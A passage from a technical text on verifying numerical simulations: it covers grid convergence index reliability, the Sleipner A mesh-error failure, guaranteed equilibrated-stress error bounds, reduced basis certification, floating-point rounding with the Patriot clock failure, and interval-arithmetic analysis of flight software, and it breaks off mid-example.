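The NPARC tutorial suggests a check that needs less computation. In its example, three meshes gave 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050 for the pressure recovery of an engine inlet. The observed order p is 1.79, against a theoretical 2, and the GCI is 0.10%. The tutorial then calculates a second GCI from the two coarser meshes and divides it by rᵖ times the first. It treats the result, 1.002, as a sign that the error follows a single power of h. However, p comes from the same three numbers, so the ratio always reduces to f₁/f₂. It will be close to 1 whenever the two finest results, f₁ and f₂, are close to each other, whether or not the error follows a single power of h. Weinmeister and Sanjaya (2024),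 in *Successive Procedure for Solution Verification Based on User Needs*, point out that it takes four meshes to show that the observed order is constant.

### How often the band contains the true value

Roache and a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) have said that a safety factor of 1.25 gives 95% confidence, citing more than 500 cases. Xing and Stern (2010), in *Factors of Safety for Richardson Extrapolation*, object that nobody had published a statistical analysis of those cases. For their own analysis, they used 17 studies of flow, heat and structures for which an exact or very accurate solution was available. These studies contained 329 sets of three meshes on which the results converged steadily. The GCI band contained the reference value in 83.9% of these sets, and the rate depended heavily on the observed order.

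| Observed order ÷ theoretical order | Sets of meshes | Band contains the reference value |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 12 | 100% |
| 0.4 to 0.9 | 81 | 91% |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 176 | 93% |
| 1.1 to 1.5 | 50 | 48% |
| 1.5 to 2.0 | 10 | 30% |

The poor results in the last two rows follow from the formula. A high observed order makes rᵖ − 1 large, which makes the estimated error small. Suppose three meshes gave peak stresses of 0.25, 0.40 and 0.41. The observed order would be 3.9, and the GCI would be about 0.2%. With the theoretical order of 1, it would be 3%. An unexpectedly high order should be a reason to distrust the estimate, but an engineer could easily take it as good news.

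Xing and Stern propose a safety factor that rises steeply once the observed order exceeds the theoretical one. It covered 97% of the 329 cases, but they had adjusted its coefficients on those same cases until it covered at least 95%.

*Richardson Extrapolation-based Discretization Uncertainty Estimation for Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Phillips and Roy, 2014) reports a separate test using about 1.6 million error estimates for pressure, density and velocity at individual points in a flow, nearly all from problems with exact solutions. Without a safety factor, Richardson's estimate was at least as large as the true error 49.8% of the time. Using two meshes and a safety factor of 3 raised this to 95.2%. A version by Oberkampf and Roy reached 95.8%. It uses a factor of 1.25 only when the observed order is close to the theoretical one, and otherwise uses 3 and never lets the order exceed its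 theoretical value. Xing and Stern's method reached 97.5% on these data, which were not used to design it.

These figures are probably better than an engineer should expect in practice, because Phillips and Roy ran each solver until the iterative error was negligible, and most of their solutions were smooth. The 1.6 million estimates also come from only 777 sets of results, and neighbouring points in the same flow tend to be wrong together. A 95% success rate over many test problems therefore does not mean that an estimate for the next aeroplane has a 95% probability of success.

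The method gives no answer when the results oscillate as the mesh is refined, because the two differences then have opposite signs and the formula for p requires the logarithm of a negative number. Xing and Stern left such cases out. Phillips and Roy assigned them an order of 0.5, which produces a wide band, and found that this worked about as well as the estimates in other cases. If the differences grow as the mesh is refined, the observed order is negative. This happens with the peak stress at a sharp inner corner, where the negative order is a useful warning that the computed value is not converging.

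A more common difficulty is that all the practical meshes are too coarse. Lockard (2010), of NASA, cites evidence that the error may have to fall to about 0.1% before a flow calculation shows its expected order, and says that practical meshes rarely achieve this. Halving both the element size and the time step in a three-dimensional problem multiplies the work by 16. According to Weinmeister and Sanjaya, engineers short of time tend to stop at three meshes and call the result good enough. They also criticise ASME's standard procedure because it accepts a mesh error once it looks small beside the other errors. An observed order above the theoretical one can make the estimated error smaller than is justified. They recommend adding meshes one at a time until the fit is reliable.

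### The loss of Sleipner A

In August 1991 the concrete base of Sleipner A, a North Sea gas platform, was floating in a fjord near Stavanger. Its builder, Norwegian Contractors, was lowering it into the water to prepare for fitting the deck. The base consisted of 24 hollow cells, and the gaps where cells met formed small triangular shafts called tricells, open to the sea at the top. When the water in the tricells stood about 65 metres above the weakest point, a wall cracked and seawater poured into one of the platform's main shafts. The base sank within 18 minutes and imploded on the way down, but all 22 people on board escaped.

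The designers had calculated the forces with a model of 23,000 finite elements. Statoil, the platform's owner, investigated the loss. *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1991) reports that the calculated shear forces in the failed area were 53% of the correct values. Shear force tends to slide one slice of the wall past the next and is greatest at the ends of the wall. SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute that advised the investigation, traced the shortfall to an inaccurate finite element approximation of the tricell.

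Wackers (2004), in *Resonating Cultures*, used internal reports and interviews with the engineers to reconstruct how the mesh was made. The designers had made the walls thin to save weight. They then found the tricell walls were too long for their thickness, and shortened them by filling in the corners with concrete. In the model, this reduced the number of elements across each wall from six to four. Some of the remaining elements were skewed, with corners 13 and 26 degrees away from a right angle, but according to the team's handbook, results were good up to 45 degrees. Veritec, a verification company, raised concerns about long, narrow elements. The team reviewed the irregular elements and corrected some in other parts of the structure, but left those in the tricells unchanged.

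The wall was also weaker than the designers believed. According to Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000) in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, the formula in the Norwegian concrete code predicted that the wall would fail at a water head of 120 metres, nearly twice the head at which it actually failed. The wall had to withstand 70 metres, or 105 with the safety factor. Because the software understated the load and overstated the strength, it didn't list the ends of the tricell walls among the critical places for engineers to check by hand. Statoil's team concluded that the design would have been wrong even with the correct forces, because the joint needed a detailed analysis of its own. The mesh error was therefore a major cause of the loss, but not the only one.

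After the accident, Collins and Vecchio analysed the wall with a program that they and others at the University of Toronto had developed for reinforced concrete. Their first run predicted failure at 62 metres. The program also used the finite element method, so the method could give the right answer. Norwegian Contractors had eight full-scale sections of the structure tested, and Industriminne Draugen's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) reports that the tests confirmed the cause. The base had cost $180 million, and the total loss was about $700 million.

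Wackers disputes that anyone made an error, because no rule prohibited skewed elements, similar ones had passed review on an earlier platform, and the mistake became obvious only once people knew where to look. But a professor in Trondheim told Wackers that a second-year student with a slide rule would have seen that the numbers couldn't be right. Wackers makes a good case that the engineers acted reasonably by the standards of their trade. But those standards let them judge a mesh by the shape of its elements and by past experience, neither of which measures the error. Solving the tricell again on a finer mesh would have tested the result directly, without hindsight. *NBC Number 06 (April 2016)*, from NAFEMS, an association of engineering analysts, now includes this as an exercise.

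An even easier check was to compare the computed forces at the two ends of a tricell wall with the force of the water on the span between them. The ends must together carry all of that force, which an engineer can work out without a mesh. The same check reveals the error in the four-element bar. Its supports must carry a total weight of 1, but the computed stresses at the two ends are 0.375 each, only 0.75 in total. Ivar Holand (1997), of SINTEF, concluded that engineering courses should put more emphasis on basic mechanics, and that commercial software should warn its users automatically when errors are likely. Correcting the programs would have taken too long, so Norwegian Contractors designed the replacement with the slide-rule methods of twenty years earlier, and had built most of it by the time the new computer results arrived.

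## Proving an upper bound on the mesh error

The missing quarter of the bar's weight shows that the four-element answer is wrong. The same imbalance can also be used to prove a limit on its error. The engineer constructs a second stress field that balances the load everywhere, not just at the nodes, and measures how far the computed stress is from it. That distance is a guaranteed bound on the energy norm of the mesh error. The engineer needs only one mesh to compute the bound, which contains no unknown constant.

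### From the residual to a bound

Let v be any displacement that is zero at both ends. If the bar moved by v, the forces that the computed solution leaves unbalanced would do the work

R(v) = ∫₀¹ v dx − ∫₀¹ u_h′v′ dx = ∫₀¹ (u′ − u_h′)v′ dx.

The last step holds because the exact solution satisfies ∫u′v′ dx = ∫v dx. Among all displacements v with energy norm 1, the largest value of R(v) equals the energy norm of the error. The residual therefore determines the error, but nobody can try every v, and trying only some may underestimate the error.

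A stress field s in equilibrium with the load gets around this. For the bar, equilibrium means s′ = −1. Integrating by parts then gives ∫sv′ dx = ∫v dx for every v, so

R(v) = ∫₀¹ (s − u_h′)v′ dx ≤ ‖s − u_h′‖ ‖v‖,

where the norm of a stress is its root mean square over the bar. This covers every v at once, and the constant in front is 1. *Equilibrated Residual Error Estimates*, a set of online notes with program code, gives the same argument for two dimensions.

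In 1947, William Prager and John Synge published a sharper version. Let w be any approximate displacement that is zero at both ends, and s any stress in equilibrium with the load. Then

‖s − w′‖² = ‖s − u′‖² + ‖u′ − w′‖².

To prove it, write s − w′ as (s − u′) + (u′ − w′) and expand the square. The cross term is 2∫(s − u′)(u′ − w′) dx. Since s and u′ both fall at the same rate, s − u′ is a constant, and the integral of u′ − w′ is zero because u and w agree at both ends. In two or three dimensions s − u′ is no longer constant, but it balances a load of zero, so integration by parts removes the cross term there too. Dropping the first term on the right gives the Prager–Synge inequality:

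‖u′ − w′‖ ≤ ‖s − w′‖.

Every stress in equilibrium with the bar's weight has the form c − x. The correct c is 0.5, but suppose the engineer gets it slightly wrong and uses s = 0.55 − x. In the top element the computed stress is 0.375, so the difference runs from 0.175 down to −0.075, and it does the same in the other three. Therefore

‖s − u_h′‖² = 4 × (0.175³ + 0.075³)/3 = 0.00771,

and the bound is 0.0878. The true error is 0.0722, which makes the effectivity index 1.22. A poorer choice, 0.7 − x, would give 0.213, which is much less useful but still a valid bound. *Computer-assisted local maximality of regular polygons for torsional rigidity* (2026), a proof about the twisting stiffness of shafts, relies on this property. An inaccurate calculation of the second field makes the bound less sharp but doesn't invalidate it.

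The identity also means that the three stress fields form a right-angled triangle, with the exact stress at the right angle. The midpoint of the longest side is equally far from all three corners. That midpoint is the average of the equilibrated and computed stresses, so the average has an error of exactly half the bound, 0.0439, which the engineer can calculate without the exact solution.

### Any approximate solution will do

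The proof does not depend on how the engineer obtained w. Suppose the solver stops after nine sweeps, as in the first example of the bar. The same s gives a bound of 0.0887, and the true error, which now includes the iterative error, is 0.0732. An engineer who guessed w = 0 would get a bound of 0.293, and the true error would be 0.289. The proof would also cover the output of a neural network if that output were zero at both ends.

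The approximation doesn't have to involve a mesh. *Asymptotically exact dimension reduction of functionally graded anisotropic rods* (2025) uses the identity to compare a simplified rod theory with full three-dimensional elasticity. This bounds the part of the modelling error that comes from treating a solid rod as a line, but it can't show whether the three-dimensional model matches the real rod.

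### Building the stress patch by patch

A stress in equilibrium with the load is easy to write down for the bar but difficult to find for a two- or three-dimensional part. One option is to solve a second problem for the stress over the whole part, but Chouly, Duprez and colleagues (2026), in *A posteriori error estimation for coarse or distorted meshes*, note that this typically takes more computation than the calculation it is meant to check. Local flux equilibration replaces this second problem with many small ones. ("Flux" is the general term for a stress, a flow of heat or a similar quantity.) In the notation used for the bar, with f for the load, the procedure is as follows.

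1. Solve the finite element problem as usual.
2. For each node, take the patch of elements that touch it and the function ψ that is 1 at the node and falls linearly to 0 at its neighbours. These functions add up to 1 everywhere, so they divide the load among the patches.
3. On each patch, find a stress whose slope is ψ′u_h′ − ψf and which is zero at the patch's outer edge, except where that edge is a fixed support. At an interior node, such a stress exists because the finite element equation makes the prescribed slope integrate to zero.
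4. In two or three dimensions, many stresses meet these conditions. Choose the one closest to ψu_h′, which requires solving a small linear system.
5. Add up the stresses from all the patches. The sum is in equilibrium with the load.
6. Compute its distance from the finite element stress.

In the top element of the bar, the patch around the top node contributes 0.5 − 2.5x + 2x² and the patch around the next node contributes 1.5x − 2x². Their sum is 0.5 − x, the exact stress, so here the bound equals the true error. The two are equal because, in one dimension, each patch has only one possible stress.

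Step 3 requires a displacement that satisfies the finite element equations, although the inequality itself does not. The step would therefore fail after nine sweeps of the solver unless the engineer added a correction. Chouly and colleagues avoid this problem by solving all their equations directly.

Programs represent the stress by polynomials, which can't balance every load exactly. It is enough for s to balance the total load on each element if the bound includes a term for the remaining imbalance:

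bound² = Σ ( ‖s − u_h′‖ + (h/π) ‖f + s′‖ )².

The sum runs over the elements, each norm covers one element, and h is the element's diameter. The factor 1/π holds for every convex element, however thin or skewed.

The rod with alternating heavy and light stretches illustrates the effect of this term. On a mesh of four elements, its computed stresses are the same as the uniform bar's, and the stress 0.55 − x balances the total load on each element. The imbalance within the elements is sin(8πx), which raises the bound from 0.0878 to 0.144, compared with a true error of 0.0775. An engineer using the grid convergence index (GCI) would have accepted this rod as safe, but the bound always accounts for the unevenness because it is calculated from the load itself.

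Even a small imbalance term matters. In one calculation by Chouly and colleagues, it makes up about 2% of the bound. Without it, the bound would be 0.054508, just below the true error of 0.054514, so the guarantee would be false.

### Unknown constants and smoothed stresses

Most error estimators in use are simpler. An explicit residual estimator adds up the unbalanced load inside the elements and the stress jumps between them, with weights that depend on element size. The error is provably at most C times this sum. Vejchodský (2005), in *On a posteriori error estimation strategies for elliptic problems*, notes that calculating C from theory grossly overestimates the error, while fitting it to experiments gives up the guarantee. For the bar, the load term alone is enough and C is 1/π, which gives the same 0.0796 as the a priori estimate. An engineer who didn't know C and set it to 1 would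 get 0.25, about 3.5 times the true error.

Zienkiewicz–Zhu estimators instead smooth the computed stress, by averaging or fitting the stresses of neighbouring elements, and treat the difference between the smoothed and original fields as the error. For the uniform bar, averaging the stresses at each interior node and keeping the element's own stress at the ends gives 0.0722, exactly the true error. But the estimator does not use the load, so it gives the same 0.0722 for the alternating rod, where the true error is 0.0775.

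A third type, the Bank–Weiser estimator, solves a small problem on each element using higher-degree polynomials. It is an upper bound only under the assumption that the higher-degree solution would be closer to the exact one by a fixed factor, which the user cannot check afterwards.

Chouly and colleagues compared all of them on the Poisson equation, which extends the bar's equation to two dimensions and describes, among other things, a stretched membrane or a twisted shaft. On regular meshes with a smooth solution, they found these effectivity indices:

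| Triangles | Equilibrated stress | Bank–Weiser | Smoothed stress | Residual, C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.130 | 1.082 | 0.960 | 5.53 |
| 2,048 | 1.032 | 1.017 | 0.993 | 5.63 |
| 32,768 | 1.008 | 1.004 | 0.998 | 5.65 |

On these meshes an engineer would have little reason to prefer the guaranteed bound, because Bank–Weiser is closer to the true error and the smoothed stress is only slightly too optimistic. The guaranteed bound is worth having for bad meshes, such as the one with skewed elements in the Sleipner tricell. A single needle-shaped triangle among two thousand made the Bank–Weiser estimate 2.6 times less sharp. On an L-shaped region, the Bank–Weiser estimate fell below the true error without any warning in its output. The smoothed-stress estimate was too low in every run on the unit square. The equilibrated bound held in all 49 computations, including some to which the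 theorem doesn't strictly apply. It could be loose, though, with an index of 2.40 when the mesh was too coarse for a thin layer of rapid change.

None of the usual measures of element shape predicted how sharp the bound was on a particular element. This is further evidence against judging a mesh by its angles, as the Sleipner engineers did, although the tests covered only the Poisson equation in two dimensions.

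Other groups report similar indices. Ern and Vohralík (2015) obtained 1.01 to 1.07 in *Polynomial-degree-robust a posteriori estimates in a unified setting*, using a method whose displacements may jump between elements. The index didn't grow with the polynomial degree, which they varied from 1 to 5.

In *A new 3D equilibrated residual method*, Parés and Díez tested their method on a cube with a load concentrated near its centre. With 48 tetrahedra the index was 4.33, almost entirely because the elements were too large to represent the load. It fell to 1.18 with 3,072 tetrahedra and 1.06 with 196,608. With an older way of equilibrating the stresses, the index stayed at about 1.8 even on the finest mesh. A guaranteed bound holds on any mesh, but the mesh may need to be reasonably fine for the bound to be useful.

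### Bounds on a quantity of interest

An energy bound doesn't settle whether the bar is safe. To bound a single number J(u), such as an average stress, the engineer solves a second problem, called the dual problem. It has the same structure and stiffness, but its load is chosen so that the dual solution z satisfies

a(v, z) = J(v) for every v,

where a(v, z) = ∫v′z′ dx. Let z_h be the finite element solution of the dual problem. As in Céa's lemma, a(u − u_h, z_h) = 0. Hence

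J(u) − J(u_h) = a(u − u_h, z) = a(u − u_h, z − z_h),

and the size of the last term is at most ‖u − u_h‖ ‖z − z_h‖. A guaranteed bound for each factor gives a guaranteed bound on the error in J. For the mean displacement of the bar, the dual load equals the bar's own weight, so z = u and a single bound serves twice. The product is 0.0878² = 0.0077, while the true error is 0.0052.

Stress is harder to bound. The average stress over the top eighth of the bar is 0.4375, and the four-element mesh gives 0.375, an error of 0.0625. This average equals 8 times the displacement at x = 1/8, so the dual load is a point force of 8 there. The finite element solution for the dual load has an energy error of 2, so the bound on the error in the average stress is 0.0878 × 2 = 0.176. The true average could then be as high as 0.551, so an engineer couldn't approve the bar against a limit of 0.45 on this average,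 even though the bar meets it. The bound is so large because it multiplies the two errors over the whole bar, while the dual error lies entirely in the top element.

Averaging over a shorter stretch makes this worse. For the top hundredth of the bar, the dual error is 9.8 and the bound is 0.86. For the stress at a single point, the dual error is infinite.

Carstensen, Merdon and Neumann (2013), in *Aspects of guaranteed error control in CPDEs*, avoid the infinity by splitting the value at a point into two parts. The first follows directly from the load, and the second is smooth enough for a dual bound. For the bar, the first part is the whole answer. A slice of weight at depth x puts a share 1 − x of its weight on the top support, so the top stress is

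u′(0) = ∫₀¹ (1 − x) f dx.

This gives exactly 0.5 for the uniform bar and 0.54 for the alternating rod. In two dimensions a remainder is left. In the test by Carstensen and colleagues, the guaranteed bound on a derivative at one point was about ten times the true error. That would often be too loose for a design with a 10% margin, but the bound shrinks as the mesh gets finer.

Solving the second problem takes fairly little computation because the program can reuse the factorised stiffness matrix from the first. Chouly and colleagues say it roughly doubles the work of computing the error estimate.

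### The certified reduced basis method

A designer may need the same calculation for thousands of variants. The reduced basis method solves the full finite element problem for a few of them and approximates the rest by combining those solutions. This surrogate is fast and, unlike most, has a computable error bound.

Suppose the lower half of the bar has stiffness μ, while the upper half keeps a stiffness of 1. Take the four-element solution for μ = 1 as the only stored solution. For any other μ, the method multiplies it by the factor that best balances the load, which is 2/(1 + μ). The bound is

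distance ≤ size of the residual / α.

The size of the residual is the most work that the unbalanced forces can do on a mesh displacement of norm 1. The stability constant α is a number such that every displacement v has energy of at least α‖v‖². Here α is the smaller of 1 and μ, and ‖v‖ is still the root mean square of v′.

For μ = 2, the residual has size 0.0417 and α is 1, so the bound is 0.0417. The actual distance between the surrogate and the four-element solution is 0.0329. For μ = 0.01, the residual is still only 0.12, which would be misleading on its own because the lower half is so soft that the surrogate is off by 8.7. Dividing the residual by α = 0.01 gives a bound of 12.3.

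In real applications, α is harder to find. A common choice is the successive constraint method, which calculates a lower limit for α from a set of linear constraints. *Basic Ideas and Tools for Projection-Based Model Reduction of Parametric Partial Differential Equations* (2019) explains how the bound also helps to build the surrogate. The program finds the parameter values where the bound is largest, solves the full problem there, adds the solution to its collection and repeats. After this preparation, the time needed to compute each new answer and its bound no longer depends on the number of elements. *Reduced basis approximation and a posteriori error estimation* (2018) applies the method to elasticity problems.

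Dividing by α can also make the bound far too large. *A Least-Squares Finite Element Reduced Basis Method* (2020) calls the bound "extremely pessimistic" when α is small, as it often is. *Goal-oriented error estimation for the reduced basis method, with application to sensitivity analysis* (2013) finds that bounding the error in a quantity of interest by scaling up the bound on the whole solution is also very pessimistic, and gets a tighter bound by using a dual problem.

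A more serious limitation is that the bound does not include the error of the fine mesh itself. *Certified Reduced Basis Method for Affinely Parametric Isogeometric Analysis NURBS Approximation* (2017) certifies the distance to the "truth solution", the usual name in this field for the solution on the fine mesh. For μ = 2, the surrogate lies 0.0659 from the exact solution, which exceeds its certified bound of 0.0417. Anyone who receives a "certified" reduced basis result therefore also needs to know how accurate the underlying mesh was.

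Masayuki Yano and others have developed reduced basis methods that use an equilibrated stress to bound the distance to the exact solution. *Primal-Dual Reduced Basis Methods for Convex Minimization Variational Problems* (2018) extends such bounds to a class of nonlinear problems.

Equilibrated bounds once had the same weakness. *Guaranteed energy error bounds for the Poisson equation using a flux-free approach* (Parés, Santos and Díez, 2009) reports that for years researchers solved the local problems only approximately, on a finer reference mesh. The results were upper bounds on the distance to the reference solution, but they could underestimate the true error. Strict versions became common again only in the mid-2000s.

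### Where the guarantee weakens

The bounds are strongest for linear elliptic problems, such as elastic structures under steady loads and steady heat conduction. In these problems the exact solution minimises an energy, and the Prager–Synge bound measures how far the approximation is from that minimum. For the bar, the energy of an approximate displacement w is ½‖w′‖² − ∫w dx, which is −0.03906 for the four-element solution. For any equilibrated stress s, the minimum energy is at least −½‖s‖², which is −0.04292 for s = 0.55 − x. The square of the bound is twice the difference between these two values, or 0.0077.

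The same comparison works for nonlinear problems if the energy is convex (shaped like a bowl, with no separate valleys). Such problems include frictionless contact with a rigid obstacle and some models of plasticity, though the gap may measure their error in a less convenient way. Problems with strong friction or materials that weaken as they stretch generally have no convex energy.

Fast viscous flow doesn't minimise an energy either, so a bound needs a stability constant for the particular flow. That constant is hard to compute and may be so small that the bound is useless. No general method gives practical guaranteed bounds for industrial turbulent flow.

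Recent papers extend the linear theory. *A Priori and A Posteriori Error Identities for Vectorial Problems via Convex Duality* (2026) derives identities of the Prager–Synge type for problems including elasticity. *$H^2$-based equilibrated residual error estimates* (2026) gives a guaranteed bound on the stress error in two-dimensional elasticity that doesn't deteriorate as the material becomes nearly incompressible, like rubber. *A new family of a posteriori error estimates for non-conforming finite element methods* (2025) covers displacements that jump between elements. *A posteriori error estimates for the finite element discretization of second-order PDEs set in unbounded domains* (2025) treats regions that extend to infinity. Where that paper drops the usual condition on the energy, its Prager–Synge estimate bounds only the residual, so bounding the error still requires a stability constant.

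All these proofs take the load, the material data and the supports as exact. Most also assume that the mesh fits the part perfectly. The guarantee by Parés and Díez requires a shape with flat faces, but most machine parts are curved. Carstensen and colleagues overcame this limit in a test on three quarters of a disc, where the index was between 1.2 and 1.3. The bound by Chouly and colleagues needs an extra term, which they don't supply, if the prescribed displacement at a support varies in a way that the elements can't reproduce.

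### Why engineers rarely see these bounds

Widely used commercial programs such as Ansys and Abaqus offer error indicators that rely on smoothed stresses. Vejchodský writes that such estimators are appealing because they take little computation, are fairly accurate and are easy to program, as they don't depend on the problem. Guaranteed bounds are mostly found in research codes and open-source software. Chouly and colleagues have published their code for the FEniCSx finite element library, and *Equilibrated Residual Error Estimates* includes a short program for NGSolve.

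The usual objection is the effort required. Pled, Chamoin and Ladevèze (2010) compared three ways of building equilibrated stresses on industrial parts in *On the techniques for constructing admissible stress fields in model verification*. The most accurate method solved finely resolved problems on patches of elements, which took a lot of computation, especially in three dimensions. The oldest needed a manageable amount of computation but was difficult to add to an existing program. They recommended a hybrid as a reasonable compromise.

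Ern and Vohralík reply that the extra computation is slight and that the advantages largely make up for it. The patches are independent, so a computer can process them in parallel, and in the two-dimensional tests by Chouly and colleagues no patch had more than 43 unknowns. Neither group gives running times for a large industrial model, so it remains unclear how much time the method saves or adds in practice. The alternative, a refinement study, also adds computation, because it needs at least one halving of the element size, which in three dimensions gives eight times as many elements. For linear elastic parts, the work of adding the method to old software, with its many element types, is probably a bigger obstacle than computing time.

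A bound computed in ordinary computer arithmetic is not quite a proof. The theorem requires the stress to balance the load exactly on each element. Chouly and colleagues checked this in every run and found a relative imbalance of at most 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ in their main calculations. That is negligible for most engineering purposes, but a strict guarantee would have to account for it and for the rounding errors in computing the bound.

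## Bounding rounding error with interval arithmetic

A computer rounds almost every intermediate result, so the bound it prints for the bar's mesh error could be slightly lower than the 0.0878 in the proof. In most structural calculations the rounding error stays tiny, but in some it grows large enough to make the answer useless.

### Floating-point numbers

Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point form, as a sign, a fixed number of significant binary digits and a power of two. Double precision keeps 53 digits and single precision keeps 24. If a number needs more digits, the computer rounds it to the nearest one available, with a relative error of at most the unit roundoff, which is 2⁻⁵³ (about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶) in double precision and 2⁻²⁴ (about 6.0 × 10⁻⁸) in single.

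Nearly all processors follow a standard called IEEE 754, under which each basic operation is as accurate as if the computer had found the exact result and rounded it once:

computed(a + b) = (a + b)(1 + δ), where |δ| ≤ unit roundoff.

Even 0.1 has no exact binary form. Its digits are 0.000110011001100… and repeat for ever, like those of 1/3 in decimal.

Small rounding errors can become large relative to the result when two nearly equal numbers are subtracted. Near the middle of the bar, neighbouring displacements are both close to 0.125, and single precision stores each with an error of up to 3.7 × 10⁻⁹. The stress is the difference between these displacements divided by the element's length. With a million elements, the storage errors alone could change the computed stress by 0.0075, although the true stress next to the middle is less than 10⁻⁶.

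### Backward error and the condition number

Suppose an analyst rounds the node displacements of the four-element bar to 0.094, 0.125 and 0.094. Putting them into the left-hand sides of the three equations gives 0.063, 0.062 and 0.063, while the actual load at each node is 0.0625. The rounded displacements are therefore the exact answer for a bar whose loads differ by 0.8%. The backward error of a computed answer is the smallest relative change to the problem that would make that answer exact, so it is 0.8% here if only the loads may change. It can be calculated without the true answer, and good solvers for such equations keep it close to the unit roundoff.

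The condition number κ limits how much a small change to the problem can alter the solution:

relative error ≤ κ × backward error.

For the four-element bar, κ is 5.8, so the error in the rounded displacements is at most 4.7%. The actual root-mean-square error over the nodes is 0.2%.

With n elements, the condition number κ is 1/tan²(π/2n), or about 0.4n², which is about 4 × 10⁵ for 1,000 elements. Multiplying κ by the unit roundoff gives an approximate bound on the relative error, up to a modest factor that depends on the solver.

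| Format | Unit roundoff | Rounding bound, 1,000 elements |
|---|---|---|
| Double (64 bits) | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Single (32 bits) | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.4% |
| Half (16 bits) | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | about 20,000% |

The last row matters because chips designed for neural networks are much faster in 16-bit and even shorter formats than in double precision.

Refining the mesh reduces the mesh error but raises κ. For the rod whose weight grows as 12x², the relative mesh error in the displacements is about 0.55/n², while the rounding bound grows like n². In single precision, their sum is smallest at about 70 elements, where it is 0.02%. With 1,000 elements, the mesh error is below one part in a million, but the rounding bound is 2.4%. In double precision, the sum is smallest at roughly 10,000 elements, where it is 10⁻⁸, small enough for engineering work.

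Bending is more sensitive to rounding. For a simply supported beam divided into 1,000 intervals, the standard difference scheme has a condition number of about 1.6 × 10¹¹. This gives a rounding bound of 0.002% in double precision and no useful bound in single precision. These are worst cases, and actual errors are usually smaller because many rounding errors partly cancel.

Iterative refinement can often recover the lost accuracy. The program solves the equations in single precision, calculates the residual in double precision, solves again for a correction and repeats. For the bar with 1,000 elements, each round cuts the error to roughly 2.4% of its previous size, so six corrections bring it down to about the double-precision level. The method works only if κ times the unit roundoff of the lower precision is well below 1, so it fails for this bar if the program solves the equations in half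 precision.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot battery that should have intercepted it had been running for about 100 hours. In its 1992 report *Patriot Missile Defense*, the US General Accounting Office traced the failure to how the system converted clock time.

The battery's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, and that count was exact. To convert it to seconds, the software multiplied it by 0.1, which the computer held in a 24-bit register. Cutting off the remaining binary digits made the stored value too small by 9.5 × 10⁻⁸. After 100 hours the count was 100 × 3,600 × 10, or 3.6 million, and the error in the time was

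3,600,000 × 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ = 0.34 seconds.

After first detecting a missile, the software predicted its next position and searched only a small region around that point, called the range gate. The report gives the shift in the range gate as 55 metres after 8 hours, 137 metres after 20 and 687 metres after 100. At about 20 hours, the shift was large enough for the radar to search in the wrong place. At Dhahran, the radar detected nothing in the gate, so the battery didn't fire.

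The stored time was wrong by only about one part in a million, and tracking depends on the difference between two times. If both had contained the same error, it would almost have cancelled. The numerical analyst Robert Skeel explained in *SIAM News* in 1992 that programmers had added a more accurate conversion in some parts of the software but not in others. This partial improvement made the system worse, because the program then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, which left nearly the whole error in the result.

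On 11 February, the Army had received Israeli data showing a shift after eight hours of continuous running. It released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February, the Patriot project office warned users about "very long run times" without specifying how long. Restarting the system would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

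### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit. The rules for addition and subtraction are

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

To multiply two intervals, the program multiplies all four pairs of endpoints and keeps the smallest and largest results. It rounds every lower endpoint down and every upper endpoint up, which is called outward rounding. The exact result therefore lies inside the interval, however many operations the program carries out.

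The bar's mesh error bound, for example, is the square root of 4 × (0.175³ + 0.075³)/3, which is 0.08780 to five decimal places. If a computer with three decimal digits rounds each step to the nearest value, it gets 0.0877, slightly below the proven bound. With outward rounding, the same steps give the interval [0.0875, 0.0882], so the engineer can safely report 0.0882. In double precision, the interval would be many orders of magnitude narrower.

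Intervals can also represent uncertain data. If the bar's weight per unit length could be anywhere between 0.96 and 1.04, its exact peak stress lies between 0.48 and 0.52. The same rules can bound a neural network's outputs over a range of inputs.

Interval arithmetic can give intervals that are much too wide. If x lies in [0, 1], then x − x is zero, but the subtraction rule gives [−1, 1] because it lets the two x's vary independently. Similarly, the displacement x(1 − x)/2 ranges from 0 to 0.125 over the whole bar, but interval arithmetic gives 0 to 0.5.

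Rewriting the formula can help. In the equivalent form 1/8 − (x − 1/2)²/2, x appears only once, and interval arithmetic gives exactly [0, 0.125]. Dividing the range into pieces and combining the results also helps. With two pieces, the upper limit for the original formula falls to 0.25, and with four, to 0.1875. This method is reliable but takes too many pieces when there are many variables. Affine arithmetic instead writes each quantity as a central value plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. If x is written as 0.5 + 0.5e, for example, the two terms in x − x cancel.

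### Rounding in flight software

Several tools use these ideas to analyse a program without running it. The engineer supplies the code and the range of each input, and the tool calculates limits that hold for every input in those ranges.

Fluctuat, a tool from the French research organisation CEA, analyses the difference between a program's floating-point results and those that exact arithmetic would give. It uses affine arithmetic and attributes the error to individual lines of code. For the Patriot's clock conversion, with counts of up to 3.6 million, this kind of analysis would give an error of about 0.34 seconds and trace it to the stored value of 0.1. David Delmas of Airbus and colleagues reported in 2009 that the company intended to use Fluctuat to automate part of its accuracy analysis of control programs. Engineers had previously done this analysis by testing and by hand.

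Astrée, which researchers at the École normale supérieure in Paris developed, proves that a C program can't divide by zero, exceed the range of a numeric type or read outside an array. It accounts for rounding when it calculates the values a variable can take, but doesn't report how far those values are from the exact ones. In November 2003 it proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 was free of such errors. According to its developers, analyzing the 132,000 lines took 1 hour and 20 minutes on an ordinary computer of the time.

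Plain intervals would not have been enough. Flight-control software contains digital filters, which smooth sensor readings by combining each new value with earlier ones. Consider the rule

new y = last y − 0.5 × the y before it,

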